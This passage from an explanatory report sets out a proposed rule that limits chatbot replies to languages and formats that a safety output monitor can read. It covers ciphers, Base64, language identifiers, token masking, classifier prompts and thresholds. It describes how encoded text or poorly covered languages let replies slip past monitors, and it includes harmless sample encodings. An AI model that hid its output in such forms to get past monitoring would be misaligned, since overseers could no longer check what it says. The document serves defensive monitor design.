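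The people in the second group also tend to have the worst alternatives. A programmer who can't get a Base64 string from the model can produce one in seconds. The Romanian worker can use a translation service for a short letter, but has to explain the context again and trust a result they can't read. Someone who speaks only one language and needs another because of an illness or a legal dispute depends on the reply more than a tourist reading a menu.

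The rule hurts speakers of poorly covered languages most, because language detectors and monitors also work badly in those languages. Bush and colleagues point out that langid.py, a common language-detection program, doesn't include Papiamentu. If an operator used it to enforce the rule, it could mistake a correct Papiamentu reply for one in another language and block it. A reply that passes the format check then goes to a monitor that may have had little training in the language. HaloGuard 1.0 blocked more than two-thirds of harmless requests in Indic languages, and a monitor that treated replies the same way would withhold most of the harmless replies that the rule allowed.

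People can work around the rule by writing in English, and many already do, but those who can't write English don't have this option. *Lost in Translation* (2026) observes that bilingual users may tend to use English with language models even when it isn't their first language. This makes the demand for other languages look smaller in the logs than it is. Using English also counts against them under the rule, which treats someone who asks in English for a letter in Urdu as an English speaker.

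Some users write in a language that the monitor covers poorly but don't need the reply in that language. A Papiamentu speaker might ask a medical question in Papiamentu and be happy to read the answer in Dutch, which the monitor probably handles better. The rule forbids this too. In such cases, it requires a reply that is harder for the monitor to read. The next section covers exceptions that could allow this and other blocked uses.

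### The argument for withholding uncovered languages

Some people would object that users can lose safety as well as access. If no monitor covers a language, its speakers get replies without the safety checks that English speakers get. On this view, an operator that offers the service anyway gives them a less safe product, and waiting until the monitor is ready would be fairer.

The objection is strongest when a harmful reply would hurt the user. In the four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, people used the main language less when sharing feelings or personal circumstances than when giving the chatbot a task. In India, English accounted for 89% of task conversations but only 69% of personal ones. Most of this gap came from differences in subject, and the language detection was imperfect. But the personal conversations often included questions about health, relationships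 or money. For example, one user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Bad advice in these conversations could do real damage, and a larger share of it would be in languages that the monitor may not read.

The evidence on whether models themselves behave worse in languages other than English is mixed. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Plainly worded harmful requests tended to produce more harmful replies in other languages than in English, except from Qwen in Bengali and Russian on one test set. Requests that used tricks such as role-play produced less harmful replies in every other language tested. In Bengali, refusals of these requests rose by 28 percentage points for Llama and 41 for Qwen.

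The paper doesn't take this as a sign of safety. When the models complied, their replies scored much lower for harmfulness outside English (for Llama, 51 out of 100, against 73 in English), which suggests that they followed the long role-play instructions less competently. The test also cut replies off at 768 tokens, and other scripts use more tokens for the same content, so some replies in other languages ended before they became specific. Vulnerable users are more likely to ask plainly than to construct a role-play, so the first result matters more for this objection. But it comes from two small models, and many of the commercial models Zhang and colleagues tested failed most often in English.

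The format rule does not meet the objection in any case, because it permits replies in the user's own language even if the monitor can't read them. To give everyone the same protection, the operator would have to refuse to reply in languages its monitor doesn't cover, which would exclude people who speak only those languages. Some would turn to another chatbot, perhaps one with no monitor, and others would go without the information.

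Whether users are better off being refused service in languages the monitor doesn't cover depends on the product. A counselling service that invites people to describe suicidal thoughts has good reason not to open in a language until it has tested its monitor there, because a harmful reply could be fatal and the operator can direct people to human help instead. If a service that translates menus and letters did the same, its users would lose a lot of useful help for very little protection. A general chatbot does both jobs, often for the same person. Its operator might withhold some subjects in languages the monitor doesn't cover and still offer the rest, but only if it can recognise those subjects in a language its monitor reads poorly.

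## Writing the rule

Small changes in wording determine whether a format rule blocks the carer's Polish medicine label or the programmer's certificate. The two-part version from the beginning blocks both, although a monitor may read Polish well and the programmer already has the certificate. There is little published wording to copy for a better version. The fullest is in two classifier prompts that Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025.

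### The published prompts against ciphers

One prompt is for checking requests. The classifier reads the whole conversation so far, including any developer instructions, and must flag it if it contains or seeks help with chemical weapons, or if the user tries to teach the model a cipher, a "new language" or some other form of encryption. The other prompt is for checking a single reply, which the classifier must flag if it helps with chemical weapons or uses any of those forms of encryption.

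Both prompts apply the ban "regardless of the actual content of the cipher or encryption". Both also tell the classifier to flag anything completely unintelligible so the team can investigate. But they warn against flagging too much. The classifier should pass a cake recipe if nothing about it looks strange, even though it could be a coded recipe for a weapon.

Sharma and colleagues used the prompt for requests with both their trained input classifier and an untrained one that followed the written instructions. They describe using the prompt for replies only with an untrained output classifier, which served as a baseline. The published ban on enciphered replies therefore comes from that baseline, while the ban on teaching ciphers was part of the trained system.

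They translated training examples into ordinary foreign languages rather than banning those languages. "New language" in the prompts presumably means an invented one, but a classifier could take it to mean any language the conversation hasn't used yet. "A language or code made up for the conversation" would be clearer.

The prompts make no exception for harmless ciphers. If a child teaches the model a secret alphabet, the classifier must give the conversation the same "harmful" label as a question about nerve gas. An operator that copied this wording couldn't tell from the labels how often the cipher ban had blocked harmless conversations, so violations of a format rule need a separate label.

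### Form, purpose or effect

A rule about encoded text can be based on form, effect or purpose. A ban on ciphers is based on form. The instruction to flag unintelligible text is based on effect, because it depends on whether the classifier can interpret the text. A rule based on purpose would forbid encoding only when it is meant to hide something. Amateur radio, where strangers can listen to one another, offers examples of all three.

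International regulations once required amateur radio operators in different countries to communicate "in plain language". According to the Federal Register (2006), the US government's official journal, a 2003 conference replaced this with a ban on encoding messages to obscure their meaning, except for certain control signals. The American rule, section 97.113 of the federal communications regulations, similarly prohibits "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning", except where the regulations provide otherwise (as published by FindLaw). Operators who send Morse code in the ordinary way comply, because they intend to be understood.

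In 2019, New York University petitioned the regulator to interpret the ban by a message's effect, so that it would cover messages that listeners cannot readily decode over the air (ARRL, *FCC Asked to Clarify Amateur Rules Governing Encrypted or Encoded Messages*, 2019). ARRL, the national association of American radio amateurs, opposed the petition, arguing that the proposed wording was vague and could weaken the existing ban (ARRL, 2019).

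Some radio rules apply regardless of purpose. An older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 95.183 Prohibited communications* bans "coded messages or messages with hidden meanings" on another radio service. Even this rule has an exception for "10 codes" such as "10-4", which means "message received".

A purpose test would allow test data for a programmer and a cipher worksheet for a teacher, but someone has to judge the purpose. A radio regulator can take its time investigating a licensed station and ask for evidence. If a station uses a digital code that the regulations don't specify, an official can order it to stop, restrict its use of codes, or make it keep a record "convertible to the original information", according to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. A streaming monitor has milliseconds to decide and only the conversation as evidence, and a user who wants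 to hide something can easily claim to be a teacher.

An effect test suits a chatbot better than it suits radio. Whether listeners can readily decode a transmission depends on who they are and what equipment they have, so the test is hard to apply to radio. A chatbot's operator cares about one reader, its own monitor, and can measure what that monitor is able to read. The rule can then refer to a coverage list of every language and format in which the monitor has passed a test. This turns the effect test into a list of permitted forms that grows as the monitor improves.

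### Which languages to allow

The same list can replace "the user's language". The next table compares the two wordings for an operator whose monitor covers English, Dutch and Polish but not Papiamentu.

| Reply | "The user's language" | "Any covered language" |
|---|---|---|
| Polish, to an English speaker | Blocks | Allows |
| Dutch, to a Papiamentu speaker | Blocks | Allows |
| Papiamentu, to a Papiamentu speaker | Allows | Blocks |
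| Papiamentu, to an English speaker | Blocks | Blocks |

In the first three rows, the older wording produces the opposite of what the monitor needs. Its main advantage is that an operator can adopt it before testing any languages. The newer wording makes Papiamentu speakers worse off unless the operator provides another way to answer them.

With the newer wording, the operator also doesn't have to decide what the user's language is. A developer in an Apple forum thread, *Apple Intelligence language*, described what happens when software relies on the device's language setting. Apple's language model was unavailable on devices set to Catalan, so the developer's app couldn't use it for English or Spanish prompts, even when the user had chosen one of those languages in the app.

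Salesforce's *Specify Languages and Locales with Models API* takes another approach, telling developers to declare which languages a request contains, because toxicity scoring and the masking of personal data work less well without a correct list. Developers can also specify the language of the response. Declarations like these could help a monitor only if they are accurate, and someone trying to evade the monitor has no reason to make them accurate.

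There is no obvious published precedent for confining replies to the user's language so that a safety monitor can read them. Companies publish language limits, but usually because of what the model can do. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the documentation for tools that let apps use the company's models, defines an error called unsupportedLanguageOrLocale for when an app prompts the model to respond in a language it doesn't support. The documentation covers safety under a separate heading, and a later edition lists language support with the on-device model. The error is therefore a precedent for limiting languages to a fixed list, but not for doing so to make replies readable to a monitor.

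Apple's handling of the limit is still a useful model. *Deep dive into the Foundation Models framework* (D'hauwe, 2025) explains to developers that an app can catch the error and show its own message. The app can also check in advance whether the model supports the user's language and show a disclaimer if not, which can save the user from typing a long question before learning about the limit.

The default message, "an unsupported language or locale was used", is less helpful because it doesn't name the supported languages. In the thread *Erorr*, a developer who kept getting it had to ask which languages were allowed. An Apple engineer answered that they are the same languages supported by Apple Intelligence, the company's wider set of AI features. A format rule should require a message that names the available languages.

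A vendor can also change the error types that an operator counts. In June 2026 Apple announced new error types, and in *Cannot pattern match LanguageModelError from a response stream* an Apple staff member marks the older family, which included the language error, as deprecated from version 27. An operator that tracks how often a language limit affects users should check that its count still works after such an update.

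### How much of a reply the rule covers

A limit on the length of encoded passages is a reasonable compromise. Checking only the main language or format of a reply would allow a long encoded passage if enough plain text surrounds it, while banning all encoded characters would block explanations that quote a single short string.

A 64-character limit would allow a full Git hash, which usually has 40 characters, and the 64-character hashes common on download pages. In Base64, 64 characters can hold 48 characters of English, or about eight words, which is enough for a short message but not for a set of instructions.

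The limit has to apply to the total and not to each string, because ten separate strings of 64 characters could hold 80 words. The operator needs a limit for the whole conversation for the same reason. A limit of 256 characters would allow about 32 encoded words. People can start new conversations, so an operator worried about severe harm might also set a daily limit for each account.

### All subjects or only dangerous ones

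An operator could apply the rule only to conversations about dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons. Most programmers and language learners would then never encounter it. But the software would first have to recognise the subject.

Sharma and colleagues wrote a similar prompt for a different purpose. They needed chemistry conversations to test how often their classifiers blocked harmless ones, so they asked a language model whether anyone in a conversation was requesting information about chemistry. A question about acid spilled on a lab coat counts, but a passing mention of table salt doesn't. They kept only the conversations that the model classified as chemistry requests with at least 99% confidence.

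Such a strict threshold makes sense for a test set, where a few missing conversations do no harm. A format rule would need a low threshold, so that it applied whenever the dangerous subject was even slightly likely. It would still miss conversations whose subject the user had disguised, which are the ones where an encoded reply is most worrying.

Narrowing a safeguard to one subject also concentrates its errors among the people who work on that subject. The trained classifiers blocked 3.4% of the chemistry conversations on top of those the model had refused itself, about nine times the increase of 0.38 percentage points across ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A format rule limited to chemistry would probably also burden chemists and chemistry students most. For a general chatbot, a rule that covers every subject but has well-chosen exceptions is probably safer and not much more burdensome.

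The rule also has to specify who can switch it off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A preferred reply language would normally be a default, since a developer of a Spanish course may want every answer in Spanish. A format rule that protects a monitor can't be a default, because the people it is meant to stop would override it. OpenAI has since revised the document, and the summary of the August 2026 changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention reply languages or encodings.

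### Exceptions that keep the monitor useful

The best exceptions permit text that the monitor doesn't need to read or has already read in another form. The monitor doesn't need to read an exact copy of something the user pasted in, because the copy gives that user no new information and an ordinary program can confirm that every character matches. This exception covers certificates and embedded images in files the model is editing. It shouldn't apply if the software will publish the reply or send it to someone else, who may not have seen the original.

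An exception for code blocks is much riskier, because a model can mark any text as a code block. The rule can treat programming languages as covered formats once the monitor has passed a test on them, but a long encoded string inside a program should still count as encoded.

When a user needs encoded text, the software can check the text before converting it. The model writes the passage in plain text and marks it for conversion. The monitor reads it, and if it passes, an ordinary program encodes it. The radio regulator similarly requires a record that someone can convert back to the original, but here the check comes before transmission. The plain version must also comply with the rule, or a user could have the model mark a passage that was already enciphered.

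Translation can work in the same way. The model writes in a language the monitor can read, the monitor checks the reply, and separate software translates it into one the monitor can't read. This delays the reply, and the software may make mistakes that the model would have avoided. Since nobody checks the translation, the user should receive the original with it, so that someone who reads both languages, such as a relative or a pharmacist, can compare them.

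Some operators will want to exempt verified users, such as analysts at a security company. Verifying a user's identity doesn't show what they will ask for, and someone else could take over their account. The exemption should therefore list the encodings the user needs and leave the output monitor running. The operator should also keep a record it can decode and review later.

### Starting and ending the rule

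A fallback rule should take effect when a test shows that the monitor no longer covers a language or format. The operator should run that test whenever the model, the monitor or the threshold changes, including when a supplier makes the change. In its notes for both February and June 2026, Apple warns that its on-device model changes when users update their operating system, and tells developers to test their prompts again. Such an update could also make a model newly able to write encoded text, on a date the operator didn't choose.

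If a single test can start or end the rule, the rule may switch on and off by chance. To meet the 90% recall standard from the earlier example, the monitor must catch at least 281 of 300 harmful replies. A monitor with a true recall of 93% would pass only a little over a third of tests, so users could lose a language one month and regain it the next even though nothing had changed.

Two thresholds solve this problem. The operator could add a language to the list when the monitor catches at least 281 of the 300 replies, but remove it only when the monitor catches fewer than 270. A monitor with 93% recall would fall below 270 in about 2% of tests. The operator would need a separate pair of thresholds for the false positive rate. The drawback is that a language may stay on the list for a while after recall has slipped slightly.

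One named person should be responsible for the rule, with the authority to start, narrow and end it. After a serious incident, that person may have to act before any test is complete. Limiting such emergency measures to two weeks gives the operator time to run the test and keeps an untested measure from becoming permanent.

The rule also needs an expiry date, because nobody has a reason to remove a fallback that works quietly. Automatic expiry could leave users with a monitor that still can't read their replies, but automatic renewal would make the date meaningless. For a minor harm, such as bad language, the rule can lapse if nobody acts. For chemical weapons, it should stay in force while someone senior to the owner decides, within a fixed time, whether to renew it. Any renewal should require a new test result and a count of the harmless replies that the rule has blocked. An owner who renews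 the rule several times without working on the monitor is treating it as permanent.

### A model rule

The following draft suits a general chatbot whose operator is worried about severe harm. Its numbers are starting points that each operator should adjust.

1. The model replies only in languages and formats on the coverage list. The list names every form in which the output monitor has passed the operator's test, including programming languages and standard notations.
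2. No part of a reply may be in an unlisted language, an encoding, a cipher, or a language or code made up for the conversation, unless an exception applies.
3. The exceptions are:
   - an exact copy of text that the user supplied in the same conversation, if the reply goes only to that user
   - up to 64 characters of otherwise forbidden text in a reply, and up to 256 in a conversation
   - text that the operator's software encodes, enciphers or translates after the monitor has passed a version that complies with this rule
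   - encodings that the operator has approved for a verified user, if it keeps a record that it can decode
4. If a reply breaks the rule, the software withholds it and asks the model to answer again in a permitted form. The user receives a message that gives the reason and names the available languages. The software records a format breach, not a harmful reply.
5. Users and developers cannot switch the rule off.
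6. The named owner updates the list after each test. The rule expires after 90 days. The owner may renew it only with a new test result and a count of harmless replies blocked. If the owner has not decided by then, the rule stays in force for up to 14 days while a named senior manager decides.

Suppose the coverage list contains English, Dutch, Spanish and the format of common configuration files. The first user pastes in a server configuration and asks for a comment above each setting. The reply includes a certificate of about 1,500 characters, far more than the limit for short strings. The software compares it with the pasted file, finds an exact match and lets it through. If the model had changed one character, the software would have withheld the reply. That would also have saved the user from installing a broken certificate.

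A teacher might ask for a page of shift-cipher messages. The model can't write the page directly, but it can write 20 plain sentences and mark them for conversion. Once the monitor approves the sentences, a program enciphers them, so "Meet at noon" reaches the pupils as `Phhw dw qrrq`. The teacher also gets the plain sentences as an answer key. Without a letter-shifting program, the operator can offer only the plain sentences and an explanation of the method.

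The third request, in Papiamentu, is about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Papiamentu isn't on the list, so the model writes its answer in Dutch and the monitor checks it. If the operator has translation software for Papiamentu, the user receives the translation and the Dutch original. Otherwise, the user receives the Dutch answer and a message offering English or Spanish. Someone who reads none of the three gets no usable answer to a harmless question, which is the most serious fault in this draft. An operator whose product only gives cooking advice could reasonably add an exception for such users, because a reply about rice is unlikely to hide anything dangerous, even if the monitor can't read it.

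Finally, a novelist wants a page of dialogue in a language that she and the model have been inventing for her book. The rule blocks this because the page is too long for the short-string exception and no conversion program includes the vocabulary. The model can write the scene in English with a few invented words, but the novelist will have to translate the rest herself.

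## Enforcing the rule

An operator can enforce the draft rule through the model's instructions, its training, limits on which tokens it can choose, checks on incoming requests and checks on finished replies. The first three make breaches rarer, and the checks deal with those that still happen. An operator that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it or control its tokens, so it has to rely on the instructions and the two checks.

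### Instructing the model

The cheapest method is to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, which takes only a few extra tokens per request. But models sometimes switch to the wrong language even when nobody wants them to, a fault researchers call language confusion.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. A reply passed if every line of more than four words was in the right language. When the question and the expected reply were in the same language, Llama 3 70B passed only 46% of the time, because it tended to answer in English. Llama 3.1 passed 99% of the time, so the fault was fixable. Models did worse when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. On those prompts,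 Llama 3.1 passed 81% of the time and GPT-4o passed 92%, though GPT-4o passed only 82% on the most complex ones.

The position of the instruction also mattered. The model Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language instruction was a separate sentence at the start or end of the prompt, but 69% of the time when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

The benchmark cut replies off at 100 tokens, about a sixth of the length of an average Claude.ai reply. If a model breaks the rule in 1% of 100-token passages, about 6% of average-length replies will break it somewhere.

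More recent models still make such errors, though less often. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, had commercial models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters. Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's translations, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of Qwen3-235B's.

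These rates depend heavily on what counts as a slip. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four small models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. About 3% of replies failed when the team ignored English words, but 37% failed when any English counted as an error. Much of that English, such as abbreviations and technical terms, was probably harmless. An operator that banned every foreign word would therefore block many ordinary replies.

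When Llama3-8B replies in the wrong language, it mostly switches to English, according to *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025). This annoys the user but hides little, because English is usually the monitor's best language. Switching away from English is more worrying. When Oh and colleagues put Korean phrases into English questions, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 24% of the time.

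With a system prompt telling the models to reply in the main language of the question, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 22% to 97%, but Qwen 2.5 fell from 75% to 26%, and to 3% when the prompt also included four examples. Asking the models to choose a language before answering didn't reliably help either. More than 92% of replies were in the language the model had chosen, so most errors came from choosing the wrong language. Since these models rarely fail when the request names the language, an operator should write "Answer in English" where possible instead of leaving the model to work out the language.

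None of these experiments tested an instruction to avoid encodings, and none involved a user who wanted the model to break the rule. A jailbreak that overcomes a model's refusals will probably also overcome an instruction about the form of its replies.

### Training the model

The best-known attempt to train a model to keep to one language is the language-consistency reward used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and an earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed languages in its working. DeepSeek therefore rewarded R1 according to the share of words in its working that were in the target language.

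To test whether the reward hurt performance, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward but stayed stable with it. Maths results were comparable, but the reward made coding results slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this because people found the text easier to read. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the development of DeepSeek-R1, notes that DeepSeek still listed language mixing beyond Chinese and English as an open problem.

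The reward applied to the reasoning text and not to the final answer, so its effect is only indirect evidence about a format rule for replies. Reasoning may be especially sensitive to such a restriction. Zhang, Huang and colleagues point to evidence that models reason less well in languages with little training data, which would explain why a reward for correct answers alone encourages mixing languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning pulled reasoning back towards the language that dominated the original training data. An operator can avoid harming the reasoning by exempting it from the format rule if users never see it, but the output monitor has to read any reasoning that the product displays.

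Choo and colleagues measured the downsides of training models to keep their replies in one language. The table shows averages across their four models and four languages, excluding English words.

| Training method | Replies with no language slip | Accuracy on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% |
| Imitating example replies (SFT) | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| Comparing good and bad replies (DPO) | 98.3% | 55.9% |
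| Comparing good and bad replies (ORPO) | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| Correcting single tokens (TLPO) | 99.2% | 58.1% |

The first three methods adjust the model on the basis of whole replies, including all the words that were fine. TLPO, the team's own method, finds the first token in the wrong language and takes the 16 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point. It then adjusts each one by an amount proportional to

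probability × (reward − average reward)

where the average is weighted by probability. Suppose there are only three candidates, a wrong-language token with probability 0.5 and two acceptable ones with 0.3 and 0.2. If an acceptable token earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.5. The products are −0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which the method rescales to −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training then suppresses the wrong token and encourages the acceptable ones in proportion to their original probabilities, so it disturbs the rest of the model's behaviour very little.

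When the team counted all English as an error, only 78% of replies passed even with TLPO, and accuracy fell by two points. They also tried scoring whole replies, with +1 for no errors and −1 for any, but the replies became steadily shorter, perhaps because a shorter reply has fewer places for an error.

Developers can also prevent much of the wrong-language output during training. Marchisio and colleagues found that a base version of Command R trained only on English examples had a pass rate of 78% when it was supposed to reply in the question's language. Making 10% of the examples multilingual raised this to 98%. An operator that runs its own model could avoid retraining it by using the method in *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which adds a "language vector" to the model's internal states as it writes.

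All these methods target accidental slips. Training a model not to reply in encoded text would need its own examples, and as with training to refuse requests, a determined user may find prompts that the training didn't anticipate.

### Limiting the tokens

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token. Masking sets the scores of forbidden tokens so low that their probability is zero. If a Greek word has a probability of 40%, an English word 50% and a Chinese word 10%, masking tokens that contain Latin or Chinese characters leaves only the Greek word.

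The software has to sort the vocabulary by script before it can mask tokens by script. Zhang, Huang and colleagues sorted the 151,936 tokens of the Qwen3 models into 94,666 in Latin letters, 27,658 with Chinese or Japanese characters, 10,355 symbols and 19,257 others. Some tokens contain only part of a character, so the software has to infer the script from the bytes in the token.

A fixed mask would stop an Arabic reply from mentioning Python or an iPhone. The team therefore built a "gate", a small network that reads the model's internal state and predicts which scripts are appropriate for the next token. The software masks the others only when the model might otherwise pick one. This works because an acceptable token is nearly always available. At the points where Qwen3-8B might switch to the wrong language, a wrong-language token was its first choice 57% of the time, but a token in the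 right language was among its top three 99% of the time.

The gate reduced stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0% of Qwen3-8B's translations and left translation quality unchanged. The share of coding problems that the model solved within ten attempts fell from 86.7% to 84.4%, though another model improved slightly on the same test. The gate also suppressed some legitimate language mixing, allowing English in 87% of the cases where people had judged the model's use of it natural.

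The gate is designed to improve quality, and some of its settings would be unsuitable for enforcing a rule. It never masks tokens in the "others" group, so a reply could switch into Thai or Hebrew. It also always permits the script of the previous word, so a reply that has already switched to a forbidden script can continue in it. An operator that wants a guarantee needs a fixed mask, which is exact but also blocks words such as "Python" and "iPhone".

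Even a fixed mask can't separate languages that share an alphabet, so one that permits English also permits Dutch and Papiamentu. Such a mask also lets through Base64 and letter shifts, as does the list of allowed characters discussed earlier. A mask is most useful to a service that never needs Latin letters, such as a Thai cooking assistant. It would block Base64 completely there, but not a cipher that swaps Thai letters.

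### Checking the request

Some users ask directly for a forbidden reply, and the software can catch these requests before the model writes anything. This avoids computing a reply that the user will never receive. For harder cases, Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Running that classifier and their reply classifier increased computation by 23.7%. A classifier that detected only requests about format could probably be much smaller.

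The form of a reply is often hard to predict from the request. "What is Base64?" mentions an encoding but has a plain-English answer. A request to make a web page work offline may produce a page full of encoded images, even if the user never mentions encoding. The reply's language is just as hard to predict, because people who mix languages rarely say which one they want.

The request check is therefore more useful for steering the model than for blocking users. For a cipher worksheet, the software can tell the model to write plain sentences for conversion into cipher. For a question in Papiamentu, it can add "Answer in Dutch" to the prompt. When the result is unclear, it can let the request through, because the reply check comes later.

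### Identifying the language of a reply

A language identifier typically learns which short sequences of characters are common in each language. For example, "the" and "ing" suggest English, while "ij" and "aa" suggest Dutch. The identifier adds up this evidence and outputs the most likely language, usually with a score. Such programs are fast enough to check every reply.

They work much better on clean text than on ordinary writing. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked volunteers to label lines from web pages in 109 languages and used them to test eight identifiers. These are the average F1 scores for four of them, alongside their scores on professionally translated text:

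| Identifier | Translated text | Web text | Web-text languages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5% | 68.6% | 96 |
| fastText | 92.2% | 72.6% | 74 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4% | 68.0% | 76 |
| CLD2 | 87.8% | 79.3% | 68 |

Each average includes only the languages that the identifier covers, which favours identifiers that cover fewer. On 76 languages that seven of the identifiers all cover, GlotLID scored 91.6% and CLD2 84.7%, with several test sets combined. On a smaller sample from the same languages, GPT-5, a general language model, scored 91.8% and GlotLID 93.5%. GPT-5 was far behind on African languages.

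GlotLID's false positive rate on the 76 languages was only 0.1%, which implies that it mislabelled roughly 8% of texts, if each language had about the same number of texts. The rate is calculated for each language as the share of texts in other languages that wrongly received its label, and then averaged over languages. The share of all texts that were mislabelled is much higher because the errors add up across the 76 labels.

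Enforcing a format rule doesn't require identifying a reply's exact language. Confusing Danish with Norwegian is harmless if both are on the coverage list or neither is. The serious errors are confusions between a language on the list and one that isn't. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used langid.py to remove stray English lines from their data, it mistook so much Shona, Irish and Scottish Gaelic for English that they had to exempt those languages. An operator that permitted only English and used the same program could let a reply in Shona through.

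Short text contains little evidence of its language. "Jeg er her" ("I am here") is correct in both Danish and Norwegian, so no program can tell which it is. Marchisio and colleagues didn't use their language identifier on lines of four words or fewer, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded lines under 10 characters. An operator can join neighbouring short lines before checking them, so that a long reply split into short lines is still checked.

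*OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that the new language identifier is at least as precise as GlotLID and OpenLID-v2, and that combining it with GlotLID gives the best precision. If the software blocks a reply only when both identifiers place it outside the list, it will block fewer permitted replies but miss more forbidden ones.

Text that mixes languages is hard to check because most language identifiers give one label to the whole passage. Checking each sentence separately works better, but checking each word isn't yet reliable. Marchisio and colleagues cite F1 scores of only 79% to 86% for language models labeling single words in mixed text.

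A wrong language label can also weaken an output monitor that uses a different threshold for each language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested this with a model that scores answers, setting its English and Hindi thresholds so that it accepted half the answers in each language. When English text surrounded Hindi content, the identifier labelled all of it English. The software then applied the more lenient English threshold and accepted 75%. A monitor should apply the strictest threshold for any language it finds in the text.

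Romanised text also causes trouble, because an identifier trained on Hindi only in its usual script is unlikely to recognise "kal dopahar ko milte hain". The averages in *CommonLID* can't show how well identifiers handle such text, because the scoring ignores script labels. An operator with many users who speak Hindi or Urdu should collect a few hundred romanised replies and test its own identifier on them.

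### Finding encoded passages

Most language identifiers assign some language even to text that isn't in any, so encoded text needs a separate test. A common starting point is Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the characters in a string are:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each character's share of the string. The table shows the results of this and two other tests on some harmless strings. The last column shows whether a program finds a readable message by trying Base64, hexadecimal (which writes each byte as two characters, from 0 to 9 and a to f) and all 25 letter shifts.

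| String | What it is | Entropy (bits per character) | Vowels | Hidden message found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Meet at noon` | English | 2.75 | 5 of 10 letters | No |
| `TWVldCBhdCBub29u` | Base64 | 3.50 | 2 of 14 | Yes |
| `Phhw dw qrrq` | Letter shift | 2.75 | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| `Krzysztof` | Polish first name | 2.95 | 1 of 9 | No |
| `getElementById` | Command in web programming | 3.32 | 5 of 14 | No |
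| `e3b0c442…7852b855` | 64-character hash of an empty file | 3.67 | 6 of 21 | No |

Entropy alone is a poor test. A letter shift doesn't change a text's entropy, because it only replaces each letter with another. The programming command scores nearly as high as the Base64, and the hash scores higher. Entropy also tends to rise with length. A long English passage has a little over 4 bits per character, more than anything in the table, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch the Base64 would also flag long passages of ordinary English.

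Counting vowels catches the letter shift, since about 40% of the letters in English text are vowels, but it also flags names like Krzysztof. A more refined test scores pairs of letters. In English, "q" is almost always followed by "u", whereas the shifted sentence contains "qr". This test also has trouble with foreign names and abbreviations, and it needs at least a few words to be reliable.

Trying to decode the string gives the right answer for every row of the table. A hash is very unlikely to be mistaken for a message, because its 64 characters stand for 32 bytes, and only 95 of the 256 possible byte values are ordinary printable characters. The chance that all 32 are printable is (95/256)³², or about 1 in 60 trillion.

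A failed decoding doesn't show that a string is harmless. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key and writes the result in hexadecimal, it looks as random as a hash, and no test of the string alone can tell them apart. Length is a weak clue, because common hashes have 32, 40 or 64 characters, but anyone can cut a message to fit.

The software can reduce false alarms by splitting programming names at their capital letters, so that `getElementById` becomes four recognisable pieces. It can then count the characters in whatever still looks encoded towards the rule's 64-character limit on short strings. An unusual surname uses only about 10 characters, so it causes no trouble. A file full of hashes would exceed the limit and need an exception or a different format.

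### A harmless reply from start to finish

Suppose the coverage list contains English, Dutch and Spanish. A programmer is testing software that checks downloads. She asks in English for a French sentence to use as a sample description, and for the hash of an empty file under SHA-256, a standard hashing method. The model gives Descartes's "Je pense, donc je suis." and the 64-character hash from the table, each within an English sentence.

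| Step | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model follows the request and keeps the French short | No block |
| Training | The French is deliberate, not a slip | No effect |
| Token mask | Every character is a Latin letter, a digit or punctuation | Pass |
| Request check | The user wants one sentence in an unlisted language | Pass |
| Language, whole reply | English | Pass |
| Language, quotation alone | French, 23 characters | Count 23 |
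| Encoded passages | A random-looking string that doesn't decode, 64 characters | Count 64 |
| Total | 87 characters, over the limit of 64 | Breach |
| Output monitor | Nothing harmful | Pass |

The quotation has five words, which is Marchisio and colleagues' minimum for the identifier to check it. If French had been on the list, only the hash would have counted, so the total would have been exactly 64 and the reply would have passed.

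This is a false alarm, since a hash isn't an encoding and nobody is hiding anything. The easiest fix is for the model to keep the French sentence and replace the hash with the Python code that computes it, `hashlib.sha256(b"").hexdigest()`. The monitor can read that, and the programmer gets the same 64 characters when she runs it.

### After a breach

The best response to most breaches is to have the model rewrite the reply in a permitted form. The new instruction should specify exactly what to change, for example "Answer in Dutch" or "Give the code that computes the hash." Repeating the original request is less likely to work. In Oh and colleagues' tests with Korean phrases in English questions, models that replied in the wrong language usually did so from the first word and rarely switched to the right one later. The software can therefore also stop such a reply after a sentence or two.

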